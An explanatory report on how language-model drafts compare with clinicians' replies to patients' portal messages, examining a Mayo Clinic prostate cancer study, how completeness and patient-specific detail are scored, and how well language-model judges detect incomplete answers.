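# Language-model and clinician answers to patients' questions: completeness and patient-specific detail

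## How patients' written questions get answered

A patient portal is a clinic's secure website or app, where patients look up test results and appointments and send questions, called portal messages, to their care team. The care team includes the physicians, nurses and other staff who may answer. They work from the patient record, the electronic file of the patient's notes, test results, medicines and treatment details. In the past few years, language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to answer the same questions. Sometimes the patient asks a chatbot directly, and sometimes a model inside the clinic's own system drafts a reply, which a clinician edits, sends or discards.

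In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found 366 studies of portal messaging published between January 2009 and September 2025. Of these, 35 were about drafts written by language models. Raters in those studies often judged the models' replies comparable to or better than clinicians' in clarity and adequacy of information. Most of the 35 studies used simulated messages or real ones with identifying details removed, so they provide limited evidence about working clinics.

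Researchers have compared models' replies with clinicians' on completeness and patient-specific detail. Studies define completeness differently, but it roughly means that the reply contains what the patient needs to know. Patient-specific detail means the facts, decisions and local arrangements that hold only for that patient. A Mayo Clinic study of prostate cancer messages found that models matched clinicians in completeness but lacked patient-specific detail. Whether that is surprising depends a good deal on who normally answers portal messages and what information they have.

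### From the patient's phone to the reply

In an invented example, a 68-year-old man treated for prostate cancer writes through the patient portal to his radiation oncologist, the physician who planned his radiotherapy: "I finished radiotherapy three weeks ago and I'm wiped out by lunchtime. Is this normal? How long will it last?"

His record contains several things he leaves out. He is having hormone injections, which lower testosterone and often cause tiredness themselves. A blood count from his last week of treatment showed mild anaemia. That week, a nurse noted after a phone call that he was getting up four times a night to urinate. He has a follow-up visit in nine days.

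In many health systems, a nurse or medical assistant reads a patient's message first, judges how urgent and complicated it is, and either answers it or passes it to a more senior clinician. This sorting is called triage. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor Responds* describes it in connection with a study of 3.6 million messages to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. Someone on the care team replied to 77.5% of the message threads, but the clinician the patient had addressed replied to only 32.0%, according to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages* (2026).

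Part of that gap is triage working as intended. The addressed clinician answered 19.6% of refill requests and 44.4% of other questions about medicines. But wording mattered too. Messages that opened with the clinician's surname drew a reply from that clinician 38.7% of the time, against 25.7% for messages with no greeting. Messages of 200 words or more did so 49.7% of the time, against 21.0% for those of 25 words or fewer. The invented message has 20 words and no greeting, so on these figures a nurse is the likelier author of the reply. (The study missed answers given by phone, and it cannot show that the wording itself caused the difference.)

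Cancer clinics can give nurses even more of this work. Quinn, Caine and Petrovskaya (2025), in *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal*, interviewed twelve nurses, two oncologists and a clerk at one cancer centre in Alberta, Canada. After the portal opened there, the department created a nursing post called "in-basket management" to read, sort and answer patients' messages. Physicians had no duty to check these messages, although it looked to patients as if they went straight to the doctor. Nurses received questions about scan results and future treatment, and one said, "A lot of things that are coming in, we can't address." When nurses can't answer a question, they either press the physician for an answer or ask the patient to save it for the next visit.

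All of this also happens on portals outside cancer care. In *Patient and Clinician Characteristics Associated With Secure Message Content*, an older cohort study, most kinds of message were likelier to come from a registered nurse or nurse practitioner than from a physician. So in a study that compares people with models, "the clinician's reply" may well come from a nurse, or from a physician answering the harder questions that reached them.

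In the invented case the nurse can handle it. She opens the record and finds the injections, the blood count and the note of the phone call. She can also ask the oncologist a question in the corridor, or ring the patient, and she knows which days the clinic draws blood. She writes:

> Tiredness like this is common after radiotherapy and usually eases over a couple of months. Your hormone injections are probably adding to it. Your last blood count was a little low, so we have ordered another for Thursday. A short walk every day helps more than resting. Call the nurse line the same day if you get short of breath.

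### How many messages, and how long each one takes

NYU Langone Health's *Digital Health Tools Are Reshaping Healthcare* summarises a study of records held in software from Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic record systems. Patients sent 1.34 billion portal messages between 2020 and 2025, and volume rose by 153% over the period. In the first three months of 2025, 42 million people, or 30% of active patients, sent at least one message. AJMC (2026) reports that the average among patients who wrote rose from 2.2 messages a year to 5.4. Phone calls fell by only 6% and office visits recovered to their usual two or three a year, so the messages added to the existing work.

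*National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* reports that patient-initiated messages to oncology physicians also rose, from 10.0 a week in 2019 to 13.4 in 2022. Radiation oncologists' total inbox items, including messages from colleagues and automatic notices, rose from 48.9 a week to 60.1.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, used the record system's audit log, which tracks what users open and send, to time replies to 919 messages by 100 clinicians at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. Clinicians who started from an empty page took a median of 157 seconds, and their replies had a median length of 34 words. That time is probably too low for a question like the one about fatigue, because the clock started when the clinician last opened the message, so any earlier search through the record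 did not count. The analysis also left out cases with more than ten minutes before typing or more than six minutes of typing. The typical Groningen reply would not qualify for the US Medicare billing codes that Guo and colleagues mention, which cover messages that need medical decision-making and more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days.

Clinicians also have little spare time to decide which messages deserve more time. Of eleven primary care clinicians interviewed for *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, six did no sorting of their own outside the section for urgent items, and some worked from top to bottom. Clinicians working this way would probably write short replies, and any comparison of completeness has to take that into account.

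### The same message, put to a language model

Many people also take health questions to public chatbots. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter used them to find the cause of symptoms and 20% to understand lab results. Among people aged 65 and over, 17% used them for any of the eight reasons. A poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026) a few months earlier found nearly the same overall figure, 32% in the past year.

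The public chatbot has his words and what it learned in training about radiotherapy. It may well list hormone treatment and anaemia among the possible causes of fatigue, but it has no information that both apply to him unless he mentions them. Of people who had used AI for health, 41% told KFF that they had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes. In the Pew survey, 26% of people who used AI for health were not too comfortable, or not at all comfortable, with sharing such details. The information the model has about a patient therefore varies between users and depends on the patient knowing which facts matter.

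In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health later saw or contacted a clinician about it. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them. When patients skip a visit, nobody with access to their record fills in what the chatbot left out.

In the second setting, the man writes to his clinic as before, and a tool inside the record system drafts a reply for whoever picks up the message. WashU IT, the technology department of Washington University in St. Louis, reports thousands of such drafts a month since the university opened the tool to all its outpatient clinicians. In 2024, the version in Groningen, built into Epic's software, sorted each message into one of four categories (general, results, medications, paperwork), each with its own written instructions for the model, GPT-4. The system added the patient's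 message and selected items from the record to those instructions, including name, age, allergies, medicines and future appointments. GPT-4 then wrote a draft, which the clinician saw beside the message. No draft could be sent until the clinician had chosen to start from it rather than from an empty page.

The model worked inside the record system but had only part of the record. From the items listed, it could have found the hormone injections and the visit in nine days, but the list does not include the blood count or the nurse's phone note. The drafts also saved almost no time. Clinicians who kept a fair part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds, compared with 157 when starting from an empty page. They typed for less time (74 seconds against 88) but spent longer reading before they began (53 against 34).

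The third setting, a chatbot that draws on users' own medical records and wellness apps with their permission, is newer. OpenAI presented it in January 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, users sign in to the portal of each hospital or clinic they want to link, and the data can include anything in their record, such as lab results, visit summaries and clinical history. At launch, linking records worked only in the United States. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Launches Health In ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has since begun to offer the chatbot to adults there on free and paid plans, and that OpenAI says more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week.

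This chatbot could find the anaemia, which the Groningen tool probably could not, but only if the patient has linked the right records. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* refers to "the information you choose to connect". If a man connects his family doctor's portal but forgets the cancer centre's, the chatbot will lack the records it needs. It also uses records "when relevant", so it might have access to a fact and not use it.

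| What bears on his tiredness | Public chatbot | Draft tool (Groningen, 2024) | Chatbot connected to the record | Care team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 words he typed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hormone injections | If he says so | Yes, if on the medicines list | Yes, if he linked the clinic | Yes |
| Mild anaemia | If he says so or uploads it | Not among the items listed | Yes, if he linked the clinic | Yes |
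| Nurse's note of the phone call | If he thinks of it | Not among the items listed | Perhaps | Yes |
| Visit in nine days | If he says so | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Which days the clinic draws blood | No | No | Unlikely | Yes |

The last row is important because some patient-specific details come from decisions that clinicians make when they read a message, so the details are not in the patient's record beforehand. The nurse who wrote that she had ordered a blood test for Thursday, for example, decided to order it only after reading the patient's message.

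### How studies score a reply

Most comparisons rely on rating scales. A rater, usually a clinician, reads the patient's message and a reply, then scores the reply on each quality under study, for example from 1 (very incomplete) to 5 (fully complete). The researchers then average the scores for the models and for the clinicians. The method is quick, and it works even when two good replies have hardly a sentence in common. But readers can't tell from a score of 4 what the reply left out, and raters may give the same reply different scores.

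In a blinded rating, the rater is not told whether a person or a model wrote the reply. This only partly guards against prejudice for or against machines, because model drafts tend to be longer than clinicians' replies, as Guo and colleagues found, and a rater who has read a dozen of each can probably guess which is which. Blinding also does not help a rater who has the patient's message but not the record, and who therefore cannot notice that a reply overlooked the anaemia documented there.

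The other common approach compares the model's text with a reference reply, one that a clinician wrote to the same message. Here is an invented draft for the man with fatigue:

> I'm sorry you are feeling so tired. Fatigue is very common after radiotherapy and can last for weeks or months. It happens partly because your body is using energy to repair healthy tissue. Light exercise, such as a daily walk, often helps. Try to keep regular sleeping hours and drink plenty of fluids. Please contact us if the tiredness gets worse or you become short of breath.

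The draft covers three of the nurse's five sentences: that the tiredness is common and will pass, that walking helps, and that breathlessness is a reason to get in touch. Recall is the share of the reference reply that the draft covers, here three out of five, or 60%. Precision is the share of the draft that has a match in the reference reply, here three out of six, or 50%. The clinician has to add a lot to a draft with low recall and delete a lot from one with low precision.

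Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, score drafts this way, sentence by sentence, using a second language model trained to find the matches. They combine the two figures using the harmonic mean, which gives additions and deletions equal weight and is about 55% for the invented draft. Deciding what counts as a match takes judgement. The nurse named a phone line and said "the same day", but the draft did neither, so a strict judge would reject that match and recall would drop to 40%.

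Cruder versions count single words. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used two of these to compare each draft with the message the clinician sent: ROUGE-1, which leans towards recall, and BLEU-1, which leans towards precision. Word counts can miss what matters most to the patient, because changing one word barely affects them. In one exchange from Groningen, about a stool test after a norovirus infection, the draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician advised four weeks and added what further tests might follow if the result was high.

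Whichever unit a study counts, the reference reply is one clinician's answer on one day, and another clinician might have answered differently. Seegmiller and colleagues therefore collected three expert replies to each of 40 messages to see how well one clinician's reply would serve as a draft for another. A sentence that lowers a draft's precision may still be medically sound. For example, the nurse left out the line about the body repairing tissue, but the patient might have been glad to read it.

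A blinded rater who has only the man's message could fairly give the invented draft a 5 for completeness. The man asked whether his tiredness was normal and how long it would last. The draft answers both questions, explains a cause, offers advice and adds a warning. But it has no equivalent of the nurse's sentences about his injections and his blood count, the only two in her reply that she could not have sent to any other man three weeks after radiotherapy. The draft can therefore be as complete as her reply and still lack patient-specific detail.

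## The Mayo Clinic study of prostate cancer messages

In *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2025) compared a model's replies to patients with those of the care team. The model, which could read the patient record, answered 158 portal messages that men with prostate cancer had sent to the radiation oncology department of the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. Clinicians then scored the model's replies and the care team's original replies. An earlier preprint with the same title (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) contains some figures that the published article leaves out.

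The messages came from 90 men whose cancer had not spread, and dated from 2022 to 2024. All were categorized in Epic as medical advice requests. The researchers excluded messages that did not actually ask for medical advice, had no reply, or had an unrelated reply. The most common subjects were side effects, medicines and radiation treatment. The messages averaged 89 words, more than four times the length of the invented message about fatigue.

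The researchers kept only exchanges of one message and one reply. Patients and staff often write several times about one problem or finish the conversation by phone, and none of that counted towards the care team's score.

### What the model had to work with

The department's own program, RadOnc-GPT, ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. It used retrieval, fetching passages from the patient record and giving them to the model before it wrote. It drew on Epic and on Aria, a separate radiation oncology database that holds information such as doses and treatment dates. For each message it fetched the patient's personal details, treatment, diagnosis and then clinical notes. For the man with fatigue, it would probably have found the hormone injections, and perhaps the anaemia and the nurse's phone call if the notes mentioned them.

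GPT-4o was instructed to write as the attending physician (the senior doctor in charge), for a reader with a high school education, and to ask for more information if the message did not contain enough. It was also told not to suggest that the patient contact his provider, "since you are acting as their provider". It was not allowed to fetch portal messages, presumably because the care team's real reply was among them. The model therefore lacked any earlier correspondence with the patient, which a nurse could read.

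The retrieval may also have given GPT-4o an unfair advantage. The instructions set no cut-off date, so the model could have seen notes that staff wrote after the patient's message arrived. In a later study from the same department, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), a physician confirmed that one reply had used later information, even though the models had been told to ignore it.

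### The clinicians' scores

Three residents, who are physicians in specialist training, graded all 316 replies blind. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy, and judged how much editing it needed. A chief resident reviewed 41 replies that the graders had disagreed on, and a board-certified radiation oncologist reviewed two more.

The graders could open the patient's record, so they could have noticed a reply that overlooked a low blood count. Hao and colleagues do not report how often the graders opened it. The blinding was probably weak too. In the sample exchanges the group later released, the model opens with "Dear Mr." and signs off as a doctor with "Best regards", while staff open with "Hi" or "Good morning". The researchers acknowledge that graders may have guessed the source from the tone.

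The rubric defined completeness as "the extent to which the response addresses all parts of the patient's message". Graders also had to consider whether the reply was thorough and whether it left out anything the patient might need to know. They gave a single score covering all of this, with no separate scale for patient-specific detail.

The preprint has scores from two graders. The third grader's scores are in the supplement to a reanalysis of the same messages, *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026).

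| Mean score out of 5 | Model, two graders | Care team, two graders | Model, three graders | Care team, three graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 4.65 | 4.48 | 4.59 |
| Correctness | 4.33 | 4.69 | 4.29 | 4.59 |
| Clarity | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Empathy | 4.71 | 4.52 | 4.61 | 4.49 |

The care team's lead over the model in completeness is small, about a tenth of a point, but each of the three graders gave the care team the higher score. The care team's lead in correctness is about three times as large. The model has a clear lead only in empathy.

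Some of the model's replies were bad despite its high average scores. In the preprint, the standard deviation of the correctness scores (a measure of their spread) was 1.05 for the model and 0.67 for the care team. With averages this close to the top of the scale, a wider spread mostly means more low scores. Consistent with this, Hao and colleagues report that graders judged more of the model's replies than the care team's to be unusable or in need of major editing, and fewer to be ready to send unedited.

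When the researchers added the four scores together, the model had a higher total than the clinicians on three of nine kinds of question: test results, the coordination of care, and the course of care. The result for coordination is surprising, since those answers ought to depend on local arrangements that the model could not know. But the total includes empathy, which may explain some of the model's lead.

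### What "comparable" rests on

The group has described these results in different ways. In the abstract of the published article, they called the model's scores for completeness, correctness and clarity "comparable" with the care team's. In a conference abstract of April 2025, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2025) wrote that humans "excelled in completeness and correctness". In the 2026 paper, they reported that the care team outperformed the model on all three measures.

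The preprint's significance tests don't settle which wording is right, because they compare the first grader with the second, not the model with the care team. Hao and colleagues explain this in an appendix. Below each pair of averages, the preprint gives a t-statistic, which measures how large a difference is relative to the scatter in the data, and a p-value. The p-value for completeness is below 0.01, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the care team beat the model by more than chance would explain.

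The first grader gave the model's replies an average of 4.44 for completeness, and the second gave them 4.69. This difference of 0.25 is nearly three times the gap between the model and the care team. The model trailed the care team most on correctness, where the p-value was above 0.05 because the two graders agreed fairly well.

The word "comparable" is based on averages that look close, and the researchers set no margin beforehand for how close would be close enough. A rough calculation from the preprint's averages and standard deviations, which treats the 158 messages as independent, gives a 95% interval of about −0.08 to 0.26 points for the care team's lead in completeness, so there may be no real difference. The interval for its lead in correctness is about 0.17 to 0.55 points. "Comparable" is therefore fair for completeness but overstates how well the model did on correctness.

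The graders' limited agreement is a reason for caution even about completeness. In the preprint, their Cohen's kappa for completeness was 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. How they understood the task also seems to have affected their scores. In a trial round with 15 other pairs of replies, one grader gave the model 3.60 for completeness and the care team 4.47. After the group discussed the results and revised the rubric, the same grader's gap in the main study was only 0.09. Fifteen pairs are too few to prove much, but a change of that size suggests the near-tie depends partly on the rubric.

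### When models did the grading

The researchers also had language models grade the same replies using the rubric, with access to the record. The models' grades reversed the order on completeness.

| Mean completeness score | Model's replies | Care team's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (three) | 4.48 | 4.59 |
| GPT-4o | 3.89 | 3.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.23 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.51 | 3.03 |

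GPT-4o and Gemini reversed the order on correctness as well. Had the study relied on them, it would have found the model better than the care team on every measure. (A fourth grader, GPT-4, is hard to interpret. According to the text of the 2026 paper it favoured the model's replies, but the scores in the supplement favour the care team's.)

Hao and colleagues suspect that models give higher ratings to writing that resembles their own. GPT-4o was in effect grading its own answers, but Gemini and Llama, which come from other companies, showed the same preference. It's also possible that the models applied the rubric's call for a "thorough and comprehensive" answer literally and rewarded explanation, while the clinicians gave more weight to whether the advice suited the patient. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

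### What the model's replies lacked

In the preprint, Hao and colleagues observe that care teams usually told patients what to do next but "seldom" provided enough education or explanation. The published article uses milder wording, describing the care team's education as "less extensive" and the model as supplying more background. Both versions present this as a general observation and don't report how many replies explained something or gave a next step.

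In the 2026 paper, the graders explain that the care team's replies are brief because staff often deal with the most urgent question first or ask the patient to call. Such a reply loses marks for completeness even if the nurse later covers everything else by phone.

The researchers conclude that the model had a limited capacity "to capture the nuanced information that clinical professionals provide". The most direct evidence comes from the replies that graders had marked as unusable. All five clinicians reviewed these again and commented on what was wrong.

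The model gave a patient who was having difficulty urinating what one grader called "generic recommendations about urination". She pointed out that he was at particular risk of urinary retention, in which the bladder cannot empty, and might need to go to an emergency department for a catheter. The model did not warn him of this. Another man had bladder spasms that had returned after antibiotics, and the model advised him to continue the antibiotics. Both replies failed to account for something about the individual patient, and the omission could have harmed him.

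Other complaints had different causes. For a patient with a rash, a grader wanted a photograph, which RadOnc-GPT could not have processed. Another patient needed his primary care clinician rather than the cancer clinic, and the instruction not to send patients to their provider may have contributed to that failure. Graders also noted that the model could not change an appointment or sort out a prescription. "Missing nuance" therefore covers several kinds of failure, and a fuller record would fix only some of them. The paper does not report how many replies fell into each group, and all of them were among the model's worst, so they cannot show how common any of these failures was.

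The supplement to the 2026 paper includes two full exchanges with their scores. In the first, a man on hormone injections wrote that after his first radiation treatment his urine stream had twice dropped to a dribble at night. The care team replied that radiation was a more likely cause than the injection, asked whether he felt he was emptying his bladder, and promised a plan once he had answered. The graders gave this reply 5.0 for completeness. The model suggested drinking less before bed, bladder training and an over-the-counter medicine for urinary discomfort, and its reply scored 2.3. The care team's reply was better because the writer recognised a possible emergency and asked about it, though the reply contained hardly anything from the patient's record.

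The model did better in the second exchange. A man had stopped taking tamsulosin, a drug that eases urination, because of cataract surgery. He was still waking at night and asked whether the drug would help, how long he should take it and when he should stop. The care team explained how to wean himself off it, as though he were still taking it. The model's reply took into account that he had stopped and told him to restart with one tablet every evening. It scored 4.7 for completeness and the care team's scored 3.0, even though the model's reply didn't cover how long to take the drug or when to stop. The graders seem to have rewarded the model's reply for fitting the patient's situation, although the completeness score was supposed to measure whether it covered his questions. If they did this often, the completeness scores partly reflect patient-specific detail, and the study's findings on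 the two qualities are less separate than they look.

### Why a specific reply can be "neutral"

Hao and colleagues also cited a classifier's labels as evidence that the model's replies were too general. The classifier labelled 92% of them "neutral" towards the patient's message, compared with 70% of the care team's replies, and labelled 29% of the care team's replies "entailment". The researchers took the neutral labels to suggest "generalized statements" and the entailment labels to indicate relevance and specificity.

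The labels come from natural language inference, a task in which a program decides how two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, are related. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the usual definitions. Entailment means that the hypothesis can be inferred from the premise, and contradiction means that the negation of the hypothesis can be inferred from the premise. Neutral means "all the other cases".

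Suppose the premise is the invented message from the man who finished radiotherapy three weeks ago and is worn out by lunchtime. Sentences from possible replies would then get these labels:

| Sentence in the reply | Correct label | Specific to him? |
|---|---|---|
| You have been very tired in the middle of the day. | Entailment | Yes, but he wrote it himself |
| You have not started radiotherapy yet. | Contradiction | Yes, and it is wrong |
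| Fatigue is common after radiotherapy. | Neutral | No |
| Your last blood count was a little low. | Neutral | Yes, from his record |

The most general sentence and the most useful specific one get the same label. The patient's message doesn't mention a blood count, so nobody could infer the result from it, and the same is true of any other fact the nurse looks up or test she orders. A sentence gets the entailment label mainly by repeating what the patient has already written, so the label is close to backwards as a measure of useful, patient-specific detail.

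The same problem arises when researchers check summaries. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) point out in *SummaC* that a summary that adds accurate background information is still inconsistent with its source in this technical sense, because the source does not contain that information. This may be a fault in a summary, but a reply to a patient is supposed to add information.

Length is a further difficulty, because these classifiers usually learn from pairs of single sentences. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) describes one widely used training set, in which premises average 14 words or punctuation marks and hypotheses average eight. The Mayo messages averaged 89 words and the replies about 130. Laban and colleagues found that classifiers do badly on long texts that haven't first been split into sentences. In one of their examples, a classifier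 gave a 91% probability that a document supported a whole summary, although nothing in the document supported one of the summary's sentences.

Hao and colleagues report one label for each reply. Strictly, a reply is entailed only if everything in it follows from the patient's message, which rules out any reply that adds advice or a new fact. Yet 46 of the care team's replies (29%) were labeled as entailed. It is hard to believe that none of them added advice or a new fact, and most of those labels were probably mistakes.

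The later study by Cao and colleagues casts further doubt on the measure. They took 51 messages from radiation oncology patients with various cancers, used each message as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis, and averaged the probabilities that the classifier BART-large-MNLI gave to entailment, neutral and contradiction. Clinicians' replies averaged 0.79 for neutral, 0.20 for contradiction and almost zero for entailment. In the earlier study, only one care-team reply in 158 had counted as a contradiction. Either Mayo's clinicians contradicted their patients more often in the later study, or the classifier was responding to something other than meaning. Cao and colleagues caution that the many neutral results may reflect the classifier's "limited discrimination".

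The study's data also allow a more direct test of whether a neutral label meant a general reply. The researchers compared drafts from Epic's own tool with replies from two systems that fetched more of the patient record, and clinicians rated those replies higher. In the researchers' view, the two systems included patient-specific information more often. Yet the average probability of a neutral label was 0.97 for Epic's drafts and 0.98 and 0.97 for the other two systems' replies. If neutral meant general, the more specific replies should have had a lower probability.

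In both studies the clinicians' replies were less often neutral than the models', but nothing links that difference to patient-specific detail, so the 92% should not count as evidence that the model's replies lacked it. The Mayo article also reports an average similarity score of 0.85 between the model's and the care team's replies. This is not much more useful, because two answers to the same question about tamsulosin will look alike even if one omits the important fact. The case that the model's replies missed nuance therefore depends on the graders' comments, which are convincing about particular patients but are weak evidence of how often the problem occurred.

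### Reply length and estimated time savings

The replies were almost equally long, averaging 135 words for the model and 132 for the care team in the preprint, although the preprint elsewhere gives the model's average as about 120. If the model gave more background at the same length, it must have left out something that the care team included. The similar length also makes it less likely that the graders simply preferred the longer text. However, the Mayo care team wrote unusually long replies, and a model might compare quite differently with replies as short as those in Groningen.

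Hao and colleagues estimate that RadOnc-GPT could save nurses 5.2 minutes per message and clinicians 2.4, but they did not time anyone using it. Four nurses guessed how long they would need to answer each message, and their guesses averaged 6.39 minutes, while the clinicians' averaged 3.60. The researchers subtracted 1.19 minutes from each average, the time an average reader would take to read the message and the model's reply at 175 words a minute.

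That leaves no time to check the reply against the record or edit it, although the researchers acknowledge that staff would need to check. The nurses also said they would have to refer 90 of the 158 messages to a clinician. The researchers still multiplied the nurses' figure by an assumed 1,000 medical questions a day across the Mayo Clinic and estimated savings of at least $2.28 million a year. In Groningen, where the record system did measure the time, drafts saved almost none.

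Mayo has since used RadOnc-GPT to email radiation oncologists at three campuses each morning with summaries of the patients they are about to see (Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026, *The Daily Dose*). About half of the staff invited to take a survey responded. Of these 55 people, 27% thought the system saved them ten minutes or more a day and 22% thought it saved them no time. Some reported that the summaries contained errors or left out critical information about a patient.

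## What counts as a complete answer

The Mayo graders used a single completeness score for both whether a reply dealt with every part of the message and whether it left out anything the patient might need to know. A reply can do well on the first and badly on the second. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of completeness and related qualities from research on medical chatbots. Most of them can be reduced to one of four tests.

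### Four tests of the same reply

Here is another invented reply to the man who is worn out by lunchtime three weeks after radiotherapy:

> Yes, this is normal after radiotherapy. It usually eases over a couple of months. A short walk every day helps. Let us know if it gets worse.

The simplest test is whether the reply answers everything the patient asked. If a patient asks whether his tiredness is normal and how long it will last, a reply that answers both questions passes. A rater needs only the message and the reply to apply the test. However, a reply can pass and still omit something the patient needs to know, because patients don't always know what to ask.

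Another test compares the reply with a reference reply. Here the reference is the nurse's reply, which has five sentences. The reply being tested covers two of them (the tiredness is common and will ease, and walking helps), so its recall is 40%. Seegmiller and colleagues use this kind of sentence matching. Other studies have a judge rate the match as a whole. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical models in nine languages, a language model reads the question, an expert-verified answer and the new answer, and scores completeness from 1 to 5. In all such comparisons, a reply can score lower for omitting any optional remark in the reference.

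A checklist avoids some of this. A clinician lists what a good reply to the question must contain, and the score is the share of those items that the reply includes. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, uses this method. For the tired man, a clinician who had read only his message might list that fatigue is common, how long it lasts, that light activity helps, and when to get in touch. The reply includes all four. A clinician who had also read his record might add the hormone injections and the low blood count. The score would then be four out of six, or 67%, which is below DeLucia and colleagues' pass mark of 75%.

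The last test is whether the reply omits anything that could lead to harm. In *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), clinicians marked each omission in chatbot answers and graded it as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening. *IatroBench* (2026) uses a similar scale, from 0 to 4, and six models' answers to one of its scenarios scored from 0 to 3. The invented reply tells a man whose blood count was already low that his tiredness is normal, and it doesn't arrange another count. If his anaemia is getting worse, he may find out late. A clinician who knew about the count could reasonably call that a moderate omission, and the reply would fail the test.

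| Test | What the scorer needs | Result for the invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | The message | Passes, 2 of 2 |
| Matches a reference reply | The nurse's reply | Does badly, 2 of 5 |
| Meets a checklist based on the message | The checklist | Passes, 4 of 4 |
| Meets a checklist based on the message and record | The checklist | Fails, 4 of 6 |
| Has no harmful omission | Clinical judgement and the record | Fails |

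### When the missing fact is about the patient

The invented reply passes the tests that use only the message but does badly on those that use the record. Completeness therefore overlaps with patient-specific detail to a degree that depends on the test.

If a complete reply is one that answers every question, a study can easily find that a model is as complete as a clinician but less specific. Under the harm test, a reply that leaves out the low blood count is incomplete, but one that leaves out the visit in nine days is probably still complete. A model that gives less patient-specific detail than clinicians could therefore match them on this test only if leaving out those details was harmless.

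Some harmful omissions have nothing to do with the patient's record. In one example that DeLucia and colleagues give their judges, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant has itching all over her hands and feet and asks what to do. The chatbot calls itching a common complaint in late pregnancy and suggests moisturiser and warm baths. That answers her question but omits cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver condition that can cause stillbirth, even though her message contained enough information for the chatbot to raise the possibility.

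### Language models as judges of completeness

Clinicians' time is expensive, so many researchers have a language model score answers instead. DeLucia and colleagues tested how well these models recognise incomplete answers to patients' questions. They used MedExpert, which has 108 clinician-written questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, each with answers from five models. They also used 1,281 conversations from HealthBench in which a layperson asked one question in English.

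Three models acted as judges: Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a version of Llama with extra biomedical training) and GPT-5 Mini. Each used three scoring methods:

| Method | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Three-point scale | Decides whether the answer omits something of great clinical significance, something of little significance, or nothing |
| Five-point scale | Rates the potential for harm, from a critical omission up to an answer that also anticipates later problems |
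| Checklist | Marks each item for that question as met or not met, and takes the share met |

HealthBench supplies checklists that clinicians wrote. For MedExpert the judges had to write their own.

The researchers then used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well each judge's scores separated complete answers from incomplete ones. The AUC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen complete answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

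The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, with the highest from GPT-5 Mini using the five-point scale on HealthBench. No judge scored above 0.56 on MedExpert. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random. Adding worked examples to the instructions made the judges call more answers incomplete, but hardly improved how well they distinguished incomplete answers from complete ones.

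That range leaves out the checklist results on HealthBench, where the AUC was 0.85 to 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues excluded these because the test was circular. HealthBench has no clinician scores for its answers, so they had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against the clinicians' checklists and treated the result as the clinicians' verdict. This also weakens the other HealthBench results, which partly measure agreement with GPT-4.1. HealthBench supplies these answers as ideal, yet 77% of them met less than three-quarters of their own checklist. Either the ideal answers are poor or the checklists include more than a good answer needs.

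The MedExpert results are easier to interpret because clinicians marked the omissions themselves, but clinicians also overlook things. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts reviewed a sample of MedExpert passages where a judge model disagreed with the original labels. When the judge had flagged an error and the original annotators had not, the experts agreed with the judge 78% of the time. These were factual errors, not omissions, and some had little to do with medicine. If the annotators missed omissions at a similar rate, some of the omissions that judge models seemed to flag wrongly were real.

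Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they often had different omissions in mind. Their reasons matched fully in 24.6% of these cases, overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge wanted a list of symptoms that should make her stop exercising, and of conditions such as pre-eclampsia that rule it out. A program that rewrote the answer to satisfy the judge would have made it longer and still left out the clinician's warning. (GPT-5 Mini did the matching of reasons, so these percentages are themselves a model's judgement.)

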